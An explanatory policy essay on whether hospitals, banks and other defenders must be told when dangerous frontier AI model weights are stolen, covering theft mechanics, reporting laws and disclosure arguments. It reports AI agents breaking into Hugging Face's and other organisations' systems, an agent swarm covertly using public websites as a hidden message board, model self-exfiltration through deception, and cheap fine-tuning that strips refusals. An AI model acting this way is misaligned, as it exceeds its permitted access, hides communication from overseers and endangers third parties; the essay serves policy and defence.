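# Whether defenders must be told when dangerous AI model weights are stolen

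## What it means for model weights to be stolen, and who would need to know

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large model has billions of them, and together they represent what it knows, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result into a fragment of text, then repeats the process for each fragment that follows. Anyone who has the weights, fairly standard software and enough specialised chips can run the model without the company that made it.

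Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic for their best models, keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. These are called closed models. Weight theft, or exfiltration, is copying a closed model's weights out of the developer's control without authorisation.

Suppose someone steals the weights of a model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer and its government may prefer to keep the theft quiet. If they do, the hospitals, banks, laboratories and security teams that would have to deal with the model's use would not know about it. People disagree about whether anyone should warn them, how soon, and how widely.

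### How a copy differs from a lost object

Thieves steal model weights by copying them, so the original stays on the developer's servers and customers notice no change. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The developer may learn of the copying from an odd network transfer or a log entry, possibly months later, or may never learn of it.

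No one can take the copy back, either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that sites hosting open-weight models can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Weights that a thief keeps on a private machine are even harder to remove, because there is no host to ask to delete them.

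Some of the developer's safeguards remain in a stolen copy of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that limits on what a model will do are often in the weights themselves, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. But whoever holds the weights can change them, and a short round of further training on harmful examples can undo the refusals. In a joint report of November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the House select committee on China put the cost of doing this to a leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

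The other safeguards stay with the developer. They include filters that check requests and answers, staff who watch for suspicious accounts, and the power to close those accounts. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reported that the company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it found to improve its safeguards. It could do this because every request passed through its own systems. If the same people had been running a stolen copy on their own hardware, Anthropic would have had no account to ban and probably would not have known about the misuse.

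### Distillation and unauthorised access

People also speak of "stealing a model" when they mean distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. The copier sends a closed model many questions and trains a different model to produce similar answers. This copies some of the abilities without taking the weights. The questions have to go through the developer's own service, so the developer has a chance to spot the traffic and cut it off. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based companies of distillation on an industrial scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. The House chairmen call the result "stolen intelligence", which is fair as rhetoric but blurs the distinction between copying a model's abilities and taking its weights, which matters here.

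People can also gain unauthorised access to a hosted model without taking its weights. In April 2026 a small group got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had kept from general release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of the company's past practices, according to Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg report. The group had reportedly used the model ever since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Neither account suggests that anyone took the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

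Criminals do something similar on a larger scale with models that their owners have left exposed. The security company Symantec set up a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service and captured the full instructions for an attack tool that searches for such models and uses them to plan break-ins. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly attempts to find models or test stolen access keys, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The owner of a hijacked model can end the abuse by closing the connection or changing the key, but a developer whose weights have been stolen cannot stop their misuse this way.

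### What is publicly known of actual thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft. None seems to have become public in the eleven months since.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their models' weights, and for an account of how they protect the weights. Alper of Reuters reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her story, that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. No replies to Khanna appear to have become public by late November. Alper also wrote that "few" cases of stolen weights are known.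 This is looser than the wording of Bengio and colleagues and should probably not count as evidence that any thefts have occurred.

There is more to go on about attempts and weak defences:

- On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal prosecutors later charged one of its engineers with planting it. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reported.
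- Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described years of internal complaints about security in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Some staff had argued that foreign governments could get hold of sensitive technical information with relative ease. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working.
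- Anthropic's own filing for its stock-market listing names nation-states, insiders and people hired under false identities as threats to its proprietary data, including its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.
- Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside them. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* carried the claim without any evidence that would let an outsider check it.

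None of this shows that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. But the lack of publicly known thefts is less reassuring than it seems, because a victim may not notice the copying, or may notice and have good reasons to say nothing. If one or two thefts had been concealed, outsiders would see little difference. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

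### What a thief would gain now

A stolen model should be compared with the models the thief could have downloaded for free, which are already useful to many criminals. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's report, public reports suggest that whoever breached several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool driven by a DeepSeek model. Stealing a closed model is worth the trouble only if it can do things the free models can't.

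The leading closed models are highly capable at cyberattacks. Mythos Preview could build complete exploits, which are working programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and the House chairmen describe it as a model deemed too dangerous for general release. Agents built by OpenAI have broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A thief would get these kinds of abilities without the filters, and could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

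The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice to develop such a weapon. The tests did not show that the models would provide this help, but a thief could discard the safeguards that the companies added in case they did.

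### Who would need to know

Downstream defenders are those outside the developer who would have to counter the stolen model's use. They are varied and would use a warning in quite different ways.

- Cyber defenders are the security staff of companies, hospitals and public agencies, and the specialist firms they hire. They can patch flaws sooner, require a second proof of identity at login, split a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and keep backups offline.
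- Biosecurity bodies include public-health agencies and the companies that make synthetic DNA. The companies can tighten synthesis screening, the checks they run on orders and customers to catch dangerous sequences. The agencies can watch more closely for unusual outbreaks and review their stocks of vaccines and drugs.
- Cloud providers rent out the chips that a large model needs. A thief without a data centre has to run the model somewhere, and a provider that knows what to look for might find it.
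- Other AI developers may face the same intruder, using the same method or the same kind of recruit.
- Allied governments have networks and laboratories of their own to protect, and they may hear nothing if the developer tells only Washington.
- The public includes a great many small organisations with no security team, as well as the voters and customers who might want to know how well a company guards its models.

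Most of the cyber and biological measures in this list appear in a table by Bengio and colleagues, which they based on dangers unrelated to AI. They add that there is little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-assisted attacks.

A developer can disclose the theft of model weights in three ways. It can make a confidential report to a government body, which does not pass the report on by default. It can send a limited-circle notice to chosen defenders under rules that restrict further sharing. These defenders might be the members of an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), an industry body through which organisations exchange threat warnings, and the notice might carry a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which specifies how widely recipients may share it. Or the developer can issue a public notice, which anyone can read, including the thief and others who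 might want a copy of the weights.

A company might disclose a theft in stages, telling the government on the first day, a limited group of defenders in the second week and everyone else three months later. So a good part of the disagreement is about when to tell each group, and who decides whether the next group may be told.

### How long a warning stays useful

Eventually a freely downloadable model will match the stolen one, and every attacker will then have the same capabilities whether or not a theft took place. The time this takes, called the open-weight lag, limits what a warning about a particular theft can achieve.

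Suppose the lag is *L* months, counted from the closed model's release. If a thief copies the model *a* months after release, and defenders hear of it *d* months after the copying, the warning gives them *L* − *a* − *d* months before the ability is widely available. If the theft happens two months after release and the warning comes three months later, defenders get seven months with a twelve-month lag and none with a five-month lag. If the thief copies the model two months before release, as could happen with a model still in internal testing, the same three-month delay leaves them eleven months with the longer lag and four with the shorter.

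Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one capability score. On that score, the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones in 2025. Bengio and colleagues, who use this figure, put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. The House chairmen cite a much shorter gap for hacking. They write that in September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier.

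The five-month figure needs some care because it concerns one kind of task and comes from a company that competes with Zhipu. The chairmen also cite it in a report arguing for action against Chinese models. But they add that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, so the evidence does not come only from a competitor. For cyber capabilities, a planner should probably assume a window of only a few months.

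In biology the window could well be longer. Developers of open-weight models can remove dangerous material from the training data, and Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist later tampering ten times as well as defences added after training. OpenAI took some such precautions with the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that even versions it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. If other developers did the same, a stolen closed model would remain more capable than open models in biology after they had caught up in other areas. No one has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, so this can't yet be checked.

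A warning about a theft is still useful even if an open-weight equivalent will soon follow. A hospital that splits up its network because of a theft in March is also better off when the equivalent arrives in August. But a short lag limits the extra benefit of hearing about the theft, because the hospital would have needed to prepare for the open-weight model anyway.

### Who took the weights

A state that steals weights would most likely tell nobody. It probably has its own chips, and it could use the model for espionage, for sabotage or to develop its own systems faster. *AI Security Priorities* warns that such a theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Much of that harm is competitive, and hospitals could not undo it by patching their systems. A warning would most help the defenders that foreign intelligence services already target: government agencies, operators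 of power and water systems, other AI developers and allied states.

A criminal group wants money, so its victims would be more numerous and often smaller, and many would be outside the groups that receive confidential warnings. It would also struggle to run a very large model on its own equipment, so it would have to rent chips or break into somebody else's, and a cloud provider might catch it doing so. It might also sell copies of the weights, increasing the number of holders without outsiders knowing.

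The third kind of thief publishes the weights, out of conviction or for notoriety. The lag then effectively drops to zero, and people who could never have carried out the theft have the model too. Khanna, quoted by Alper, drew a similar distinction, writing that theft by China could wipe out the American lead, while theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity. After publication, secrecy would protect little, although a file posted under another name might pass for an ordinary open-weight release for a while. A warning before publication could still give defenders a head start.

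One of these cases can also turn into another, since a state's copy can leak and a criminal can sell to a state. A developer that finds traces of copying in its logs may not know for weeks which kind of thief it is dealing with, so whoever decides whether to issue a warning may have to do so before finding out.

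## What current rules make a developer report, and to whom

Suppose a developer discovers that someone copied the weights of its best model last month, and as far as it knows the copy hasn't hurt anyone yet. In Europe it would probably have to tell a regulator within five days. In the United States no general rule now in force clearly requires it to tell any government body, though a company listed on a stock exchange might have to tell its investors. Seven rules could apply:

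| Rule | Does a theft without harm trigger it? | Deadline | Recipient | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Doubtful | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential; officials may share with foreign governments under an agreement |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Probably | Five days | As above | As above |
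| California SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Optional, to state bodies and the federal government |
| New York RAISE Act (enforced from January 2027) | No | 72 hours, or 24 as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Optional, to other government bodies |
| Illinois SB 315 (not yet in force) | No | 72 hours, or 24 as in California | State emergency agency and Attorney General | Optional, to state bodies and the federal government |
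| CIRCIA, the federal law on critical infrastructure (final rule unfinished in late September 2026) | Possibly, if the developer counts as critical infrastructure | 72 hours | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Required within the federal government; anonymised threat data to defenders |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for listed companies | Only if the theft is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it is | The public | Already public |

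### The European five-day limit

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of model weights that has not yet caused harm doesn't obviously fit this definition.

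The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is more specific. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. It gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The glossary's definition of "(self-)exfiltration" includes a transfer by "an unauthorised actor", so theft by people counts as well as a model copying itself out. The duty applies throughout the model's life, including development before release.

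A developer that wanted to stay silent could still argue that it need not report. The five-day limit applies when the model's "involvement" led to the breach, and being stolen is not obviously the same as leading to the theft. The Act's definitions also override the glossary's, and the Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. However, Samwald and colleagues explicitly name weight exfiltration and ask readers to interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to reduce large-scale risks. The better reading is probably that a signatory must report. Reporting would also concede little, since the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

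The first report must cover the dates, the chain of events, the model involved, any harm and victims, and the developer's response so far. It must also include any action the developer recommends to the authorities, which could include warning cloud providers. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, but the definition of "resolved" requires only corrective measures and, "if possible", repair of the harm, so a developer could stop reporting while the thief still has the weights.

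Article 78 of the Act makes these reports confidential. However, it allows the Commission and member states to share them with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Under such an agreement, the US government could learn from the EU that an American company's model weights had been stolen.

### Three state laws that wait for an injury

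California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define the same way. In State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only where this "results in death or bodily injury". The same condition appears in the RAISE Act rewrite considered by the New York State Assembly (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

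A developer whose weights are stolen has nothing to report under this category if nobody has been hurt. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer could believe that the thief was about to attack a hospital and still have no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

The injury condition is particularly hard to apply to theft. The developer can't see what a thief does with the copy, so it would learn of an injury only if somebody else traced an attack back to the model. Investigators at a hospital would have little reason to look for a stolen model if nobody had told them of a theft. The reporting duty might therefore never arise, even if people died. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins once the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief". This lowers the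 standard of proof, but the belief must still be that the theft has injured someone.

A developer might have to report a model that tricked it and copied out its own weights. A separate category of incident covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The incident is reportable even if nobody is injured. A copy made by a foreign intelligence service would not fall into this category.

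New York's legislators originally passed a broader rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights. The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the harm didn't need to have happened. The theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would very likely have qualified. Before enforcement began, the state replaced this text with language closer to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

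New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California, 72 hours rather than 15 days, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls a significant difference. The start date of Illinois's 72-hour duty is less clear. The Illinois Act starts the framework and audit duties in January 2028 but gives no separate date for incident reporting, which suggests that reporting begins when the Act takes effect in January 2027. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the 2028 duties.

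If a theft injured someone and the developer reported it, the report would include the date, why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. In California and Illinois, officials "may transmit" the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security when they do. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. None of the three provisions mentions hospitals, companies or foreign governments as recipients, and all three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests.

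Each state will also publish an annual summary of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries must be anonymous and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security. Because so few companies train models of this size, officials may have to be very vague to avoid identifying the victim.

### The federal rules

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its reporting duty depends on a rule that CISA has been slow to finish. In July 2026, CISA was aiming to finish the rule by September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Fein, Skeath and Leslie wrote on 4 September, in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), that the rule "may finally be taking shape". It was still unfinished on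 21 September, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026).

CIRCIA could be the most useful American rule for this case. The Act covers incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, and the theft of a frontier model would seem to qualify even if no one was hurt. It is less clear who must report, because AI development isn't one of the government's critical-infrastructure sectors. To be covered, a developer would probably have to count as an information-technology company. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover most companies in the listed sectors that are larger than a small business. That might include the large developers, but the final rule could cover a different set of companies.

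The Act also requires more information sharing than the state laws do. CISA must share reports with other federal agencies. If a report involves a continuing threat, CISA must also look for technical clues, such as the addresses of an intruder's servers, that it can send to defenders without identifying the victim. Another AI company could use those clues to spot the same intruder, but a hospital that received them wouldn't necessarily learn that a dangerous model had been stolen.

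Once CIRCIA reporting begins, state officials may receive less information. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, and that rule need not require the developer to tell the state anything.

The SEC's rule differs because it exists to protect investors. A listed company has four business days to disclose a material cyber incident, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes in a comparison with the Illinois deadline. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would think it important. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, so a developer still working out what the thief took may have longer, though it must decide without unreasonable delay. The rule also allows some delay on national-security grounds.

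Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed, and Anthropic has filed for a listing. A developer that remains private has no such duty. Whether a listed company had to report a theft would depend largely on how much its business relies on the stolen model. A company that sells little except access to its models could hardly tell investors that the theft of its best one was unimportant. Alphabet might be able to, because it also has an enormous advertising business.

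This is the only rule here that requires a public notice, but the notice would be of limited use to defenders. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It doesn't have to explain what the stolen model can do, and it may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. A hospital's security team could read the filing and still not know whether to expect better phishing emails or attacks on previously unknown flaws.

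### What developers have promised

California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. A theft that injures no one isn't a critical safety incident, so a framework can satisfy the law without naming anyone the company would tell about such a theft.

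The promises that companies had made by 2025 were mostly about other events:

- Anthropic, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, undertook to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard.
- Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework that it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a danger threshold and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety.
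- xAI listed notifying law enforcement among the steps it might take on learning of an imminent threat of serious harm.

The Google DeepMind or xAI wording could cover a theft in some circumstances. But none of these companies promised to tell anyone simply because its weights had been stolen, and none promised to warn the hospitals or cloud providers that might have to deal with the consequences.

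California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company whose framework included a firm promise to warn cloud providers would arguably be bound by it, which gives cautious companies a reason not to make such promises. The company could later drop the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

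On 29 April 2026, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked for each company's policy on notifying the US government if it "detects, suspects, or reasonably assesses" that a Chinese or other foreign-linked actor has accessed, copied or exfiltrated its weights. They asked the same about a model or agent that tries to exfiltrate weights, and told any company without a policy to say so and explain why. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) gives the text of the letter.

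The senators' threshold is far lower than that in the state laws, because suspicion would be enough and nobody would need to be hurt. But their question covers only foreign thieves and only reports to the federal government, so a company could answer it fully without saying whether it would ever warn a defender. The letter asked for replies by 26 May, though Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gave the date as 20 May. No company's reply appears to be public.

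Banks raised the subject again in August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. In a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggested that unreleased models may fall outside existing oversight, and he urged the administration to close the gaps and protect these models from theft. The state definitions do cover unreleased models that are large enough, but the laws' injury condition limits when a theft must be reported.

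### Whether theft should be reportable without harm

Arnold and Llerena think developers should have to report model theft and loss of control "even in the absence of harm". They wrote in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and concluded that the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report even that. They object that if a law only produces reports of deaths and enormous losses, officials learn little from it that they wouldn't learn anyway. Officials need reports to find out how serious an incident is, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on the developer already knowing.

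More generally, they would base reporting on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. One of their examples is evidence of a security failure, which would clearly include the theft of a frontier model's weights.

The main argument for narrow triggers is that reporting creates burdens and risks. Writing reports takes time from people who are trying to contain the incident, and each report gives sensitive material to another organisation that might leak it. An agency that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss the serious one. A duty to report that begins when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look very hard.

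Arnold and Llerena accept a good deal of this. They would use narrow categories for demanding disclosures and wider ones where the report is little more than a date and a summary, as it is now. If a full report would interfere with the response, the developer could send a bare notice first and the details later. They also want clear rules on confidentiality. They discuss the incentive not to look in relation to risk assessments rather than theft, and propose minimum requirements so that a company can't avoid reporting by checking less. The equivalent for theft would be a minimum standard for monitoring access to weights.

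The objection that reporting is too burdensome seems weak for theft. Confirmed thefts of frontier weights are so rare that none is publicly known, and a developer that found one would be investigating it anyway, so a three-line notice would add almost no work.

If legislators deleted the injury condition from the state laws, the laws would cover any "unauthorized access" to weights, including by an engineer who opened the wrong folder. New York's first version dealt with this by requiring evidence of increased risk, but that could lead to disputes over how much risk a particular model poses. It would probably be simpler to require a report whenever a developer has good reason to believe that a copy of a frontier model's weights has left its control.

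### Defenders whom no rule reaches

If the rules required developers to report more incidents, officials would receive more reports but still wouldn't have to share them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a report that stays with a state agency with little authority brings the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. They want governments to have the power to inform vulnerable companies and the public "where appropriate", which would still leave the decision to officials.

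At present no rule requires anyone to tell hospitals, banks, water companies, synthetic-DNA companies or cloud providers that a dangerous model's weights have been stolen. A public-health agency in California might receive a report as an "appropriate" state agency if an official thought to send it one, but only after the theft had injured someone. Rival developers have no right to a warning either, even if the same intruder is inside their networks.

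Allied governments outside the European Union depend on what EU or US officials decide to share. If thieves stole the weights of a privately held American developer's model, a British hospital would learn of it only if the developer voluntarily disclosed the theft, a journalist found out, or EU or US officials told the British government and it passed the information on.

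## The case for telling defenders and the public promptly

People who favour prompt disclosure would have the developer, or a government it reports to, warn defenders within days of discovering a theft and tell the public at the same time or soon after. That way, the British hospital's warning would not depend on chance.

Nobody seems to have argued this position in full for model weights. Arnold and Llerena come closest, proposing that governments be able to inform vulnerable companies and the public. Their example of information that companies need is a software flaw that affects many of them. They don't say whether officials should announce the theft of a model publicly or warn only defenders.

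Others have supported openness about related events. When OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it said it was publishing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI has since promised a framework for disclosing similar events, but a company could disclose its agents' misbehaviour and still hide a theft. American agencies also published their September warning about distillation, which eSecurity Planet covered, but that warning had an obvious use because developers can still block distillation. Most of the arguments below therefore rest on analogy, particularly with software flaws.

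### Secrecy keeps only the defenders ignorant

A thief who has copied a model's weights already knows about the theft, so a developer who stays silent hides it from the people who may have to deal with the model's use. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the same point about software after a Microsoft manager compared publishing flaws to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, replying in *Full Disclosure* (2001) that "there actually is a fire".

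The argument for prompt disclosure is stronger for stolen weights than it was for software flaws, because publishing the details of a flaw may give attackers a method they didn't have, while announcing a theft doesn't give anyone the weights. The developer can also leave out how the thief got in.

An announcement alerts the thief that the developer has noticed the theft. A spy who is still inside the network might then erase evidence, and a criminal might use or sell the copy sooner. These risks could justify a delay of days while investigators shut the intruder out, but they are a poor reason to wait months. Publicity might also prompt other criminals to look for a copy, though this is less likely with a notice sent only to defenders.

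### Why the first weeks matter

Schneier plotted the danger from a software flaw over time and called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps when somebody writes a tool to exploit it. The danger from a stolen model would probably rise as the thief strips out its refusals, finds enough chips to run it and learns what it can do. Defenders avoid more of the danger if they prepare before it rises.

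Preparation also takes time, which uses up some of the months before open-weight models catch up. If the theft comes two months after release and a hospital needs two months to split up its network, an immediate warning lets it finish eight months before open-weight models catch up when they lag by twelve months, but only one month before when they lag by five. If the warning comes a month late, the hospital loses an eighth of that benefit in the first case and all of it in the second, so speed matters more when the lag is short.

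The closest public case to a theft of weights shows that early notices can be useful but unreliable. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026 and began telling customers the next day. At that point, it had found no sign that anyone had accessed their models. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that, after a second break-in in October, the company disclosed in November that intruders had accessed incomplete weights belonging to some customers. Nothing suggests that these weights came from a frontier developer's model.

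One Fireworks customer, the software company Notion, heard of the incident on 2 November. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks did not tell Notion until 6 November that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Notion was therefore able to act on an incomplete warning, although it had a connection it could cut, and a hospital facing a stolen model has no such connection.

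### The claim to know

A developer that builds a dangerous model and loses control of it has put other people at risk without their consent. Arguably it owes them the truth even if they can't do much about it, just as a company that spills chemicals into a river owes the truth to the town downstream. Most people would probably accept a delay if publicity would clearly put them in more danger, so this duty isn't absolute, but it still requires the developer to justify its silence.

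Warning only some defenders also raises a question of fairness. In 2001 CERT, an American clearing house for software flaws, gave software companies 45 days' notice before publishing a flaw, but told its paying subscribers immediately. Schneier thought that having a group of insiders created its own problems. A selective warning about a stolen model would probably reach large banks first, even though many of a criminal thief's victims would be small organisations.

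### What outside experts can find

Arnold and Llerena value public scrutiny partly because most of the experts who analysed the Hugging Face break-in worked outside government, and many of the useful questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted a 13-point list of things to investigate.

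Outsiders then found activity that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. In September, researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. According to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, the Hugging Face news had prompted the search, and OpenAI had reportedly known about the activity for weeks. The researchers later added ten more websites to their findings. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, reports that the research group Transluce used public traces to move the date of the earliest known agent activity from May to March.

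This is good evidence that publicity about one incident can expose others. The evidence applies only partly to theft, because the agents had left messages on public websites. A thief running a model on a private machine would leave nothing similar, and only the developer would have the logs of the copying. Outsiders could still watch criminal forums for offers to sell the model, or check the code used in new attacks for patterns typical of its output. They would also produce some false leads. Much of what volunteers found in September lacked independent confirmation, as Axios noted in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

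### The incentive to prevent theft

A developer that can hide a theft has less reason to prevent one. Suppose a security measure reduces the yearly chance of theft by *x*. A theft costs the developer *K* in lost competitive advantage, and another *R* in lost customers and political trouble if the public finds out, which happens with probability *q*. The measure is worth *x*(*K* + *qR*) a year to the developer.

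Suppose, for illustration, that *x* is two percentage points, *K* is $500 million and *R* is $2 billion. The measure is then worth $14 million a year if the public learns of one theft in ten, and $50 million if it learns of every theft. Harm to hospitals and other victims enters the developer's calculation only through *R*, so without publicity or legal liability the developer can largely ignore that harm.

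Customers also have little other information about how well developers guard their models. Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments, according to Bengio and colleagues. Fear of publicity would give developers another reason not to look for thefts, which makes minimum monitoring standards more important.

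### The dispute over software flaws

The best evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour comes from software. In the early years of computing, people who found a flaw quietly told the company that made the program. CERT, founded in 1988, checked reports of flaws, alerted the companies and published the details once a fix was available. Companies could therefore delay publication by not fixing the flaw. Schneier recounts that many flaws went unfixed for years, and that some companies threatened the researchers who found them.

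In the 1990s, frustrated researchers began publishing everything they found, including how to exploit flaws, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. According to Schneier, this practice, known as full disclosure, made companies fix flaws much faster.

Attackers also read the mailing lists. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), the Microsoft manager whom Schneier was answering, blamed a series of worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) on published instructions. He pointed out that the worms used the published techniques and, in some cases, identical code. He added that few people had installed the fixes, which had been available for up to a year.

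Culp's most relevant point for stolen weights is that publicity had persuaded companies to write fixes but hadn't persuaded their customers to install them. If the same is true of model theft, public notice would change how developers guard their models more than how hospitals guard their networks.

Most researchers eventually moved away from both secrecy, which gave companies no reason to act, and immediate publication, which exposed users before they had a fix. The compromise, first known as responsible disclosure, was to tell the company privately and publish once it had dealt with the flaw. Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* describes a version in which the company dealt with the flaw "at some later date", which still let it stall.

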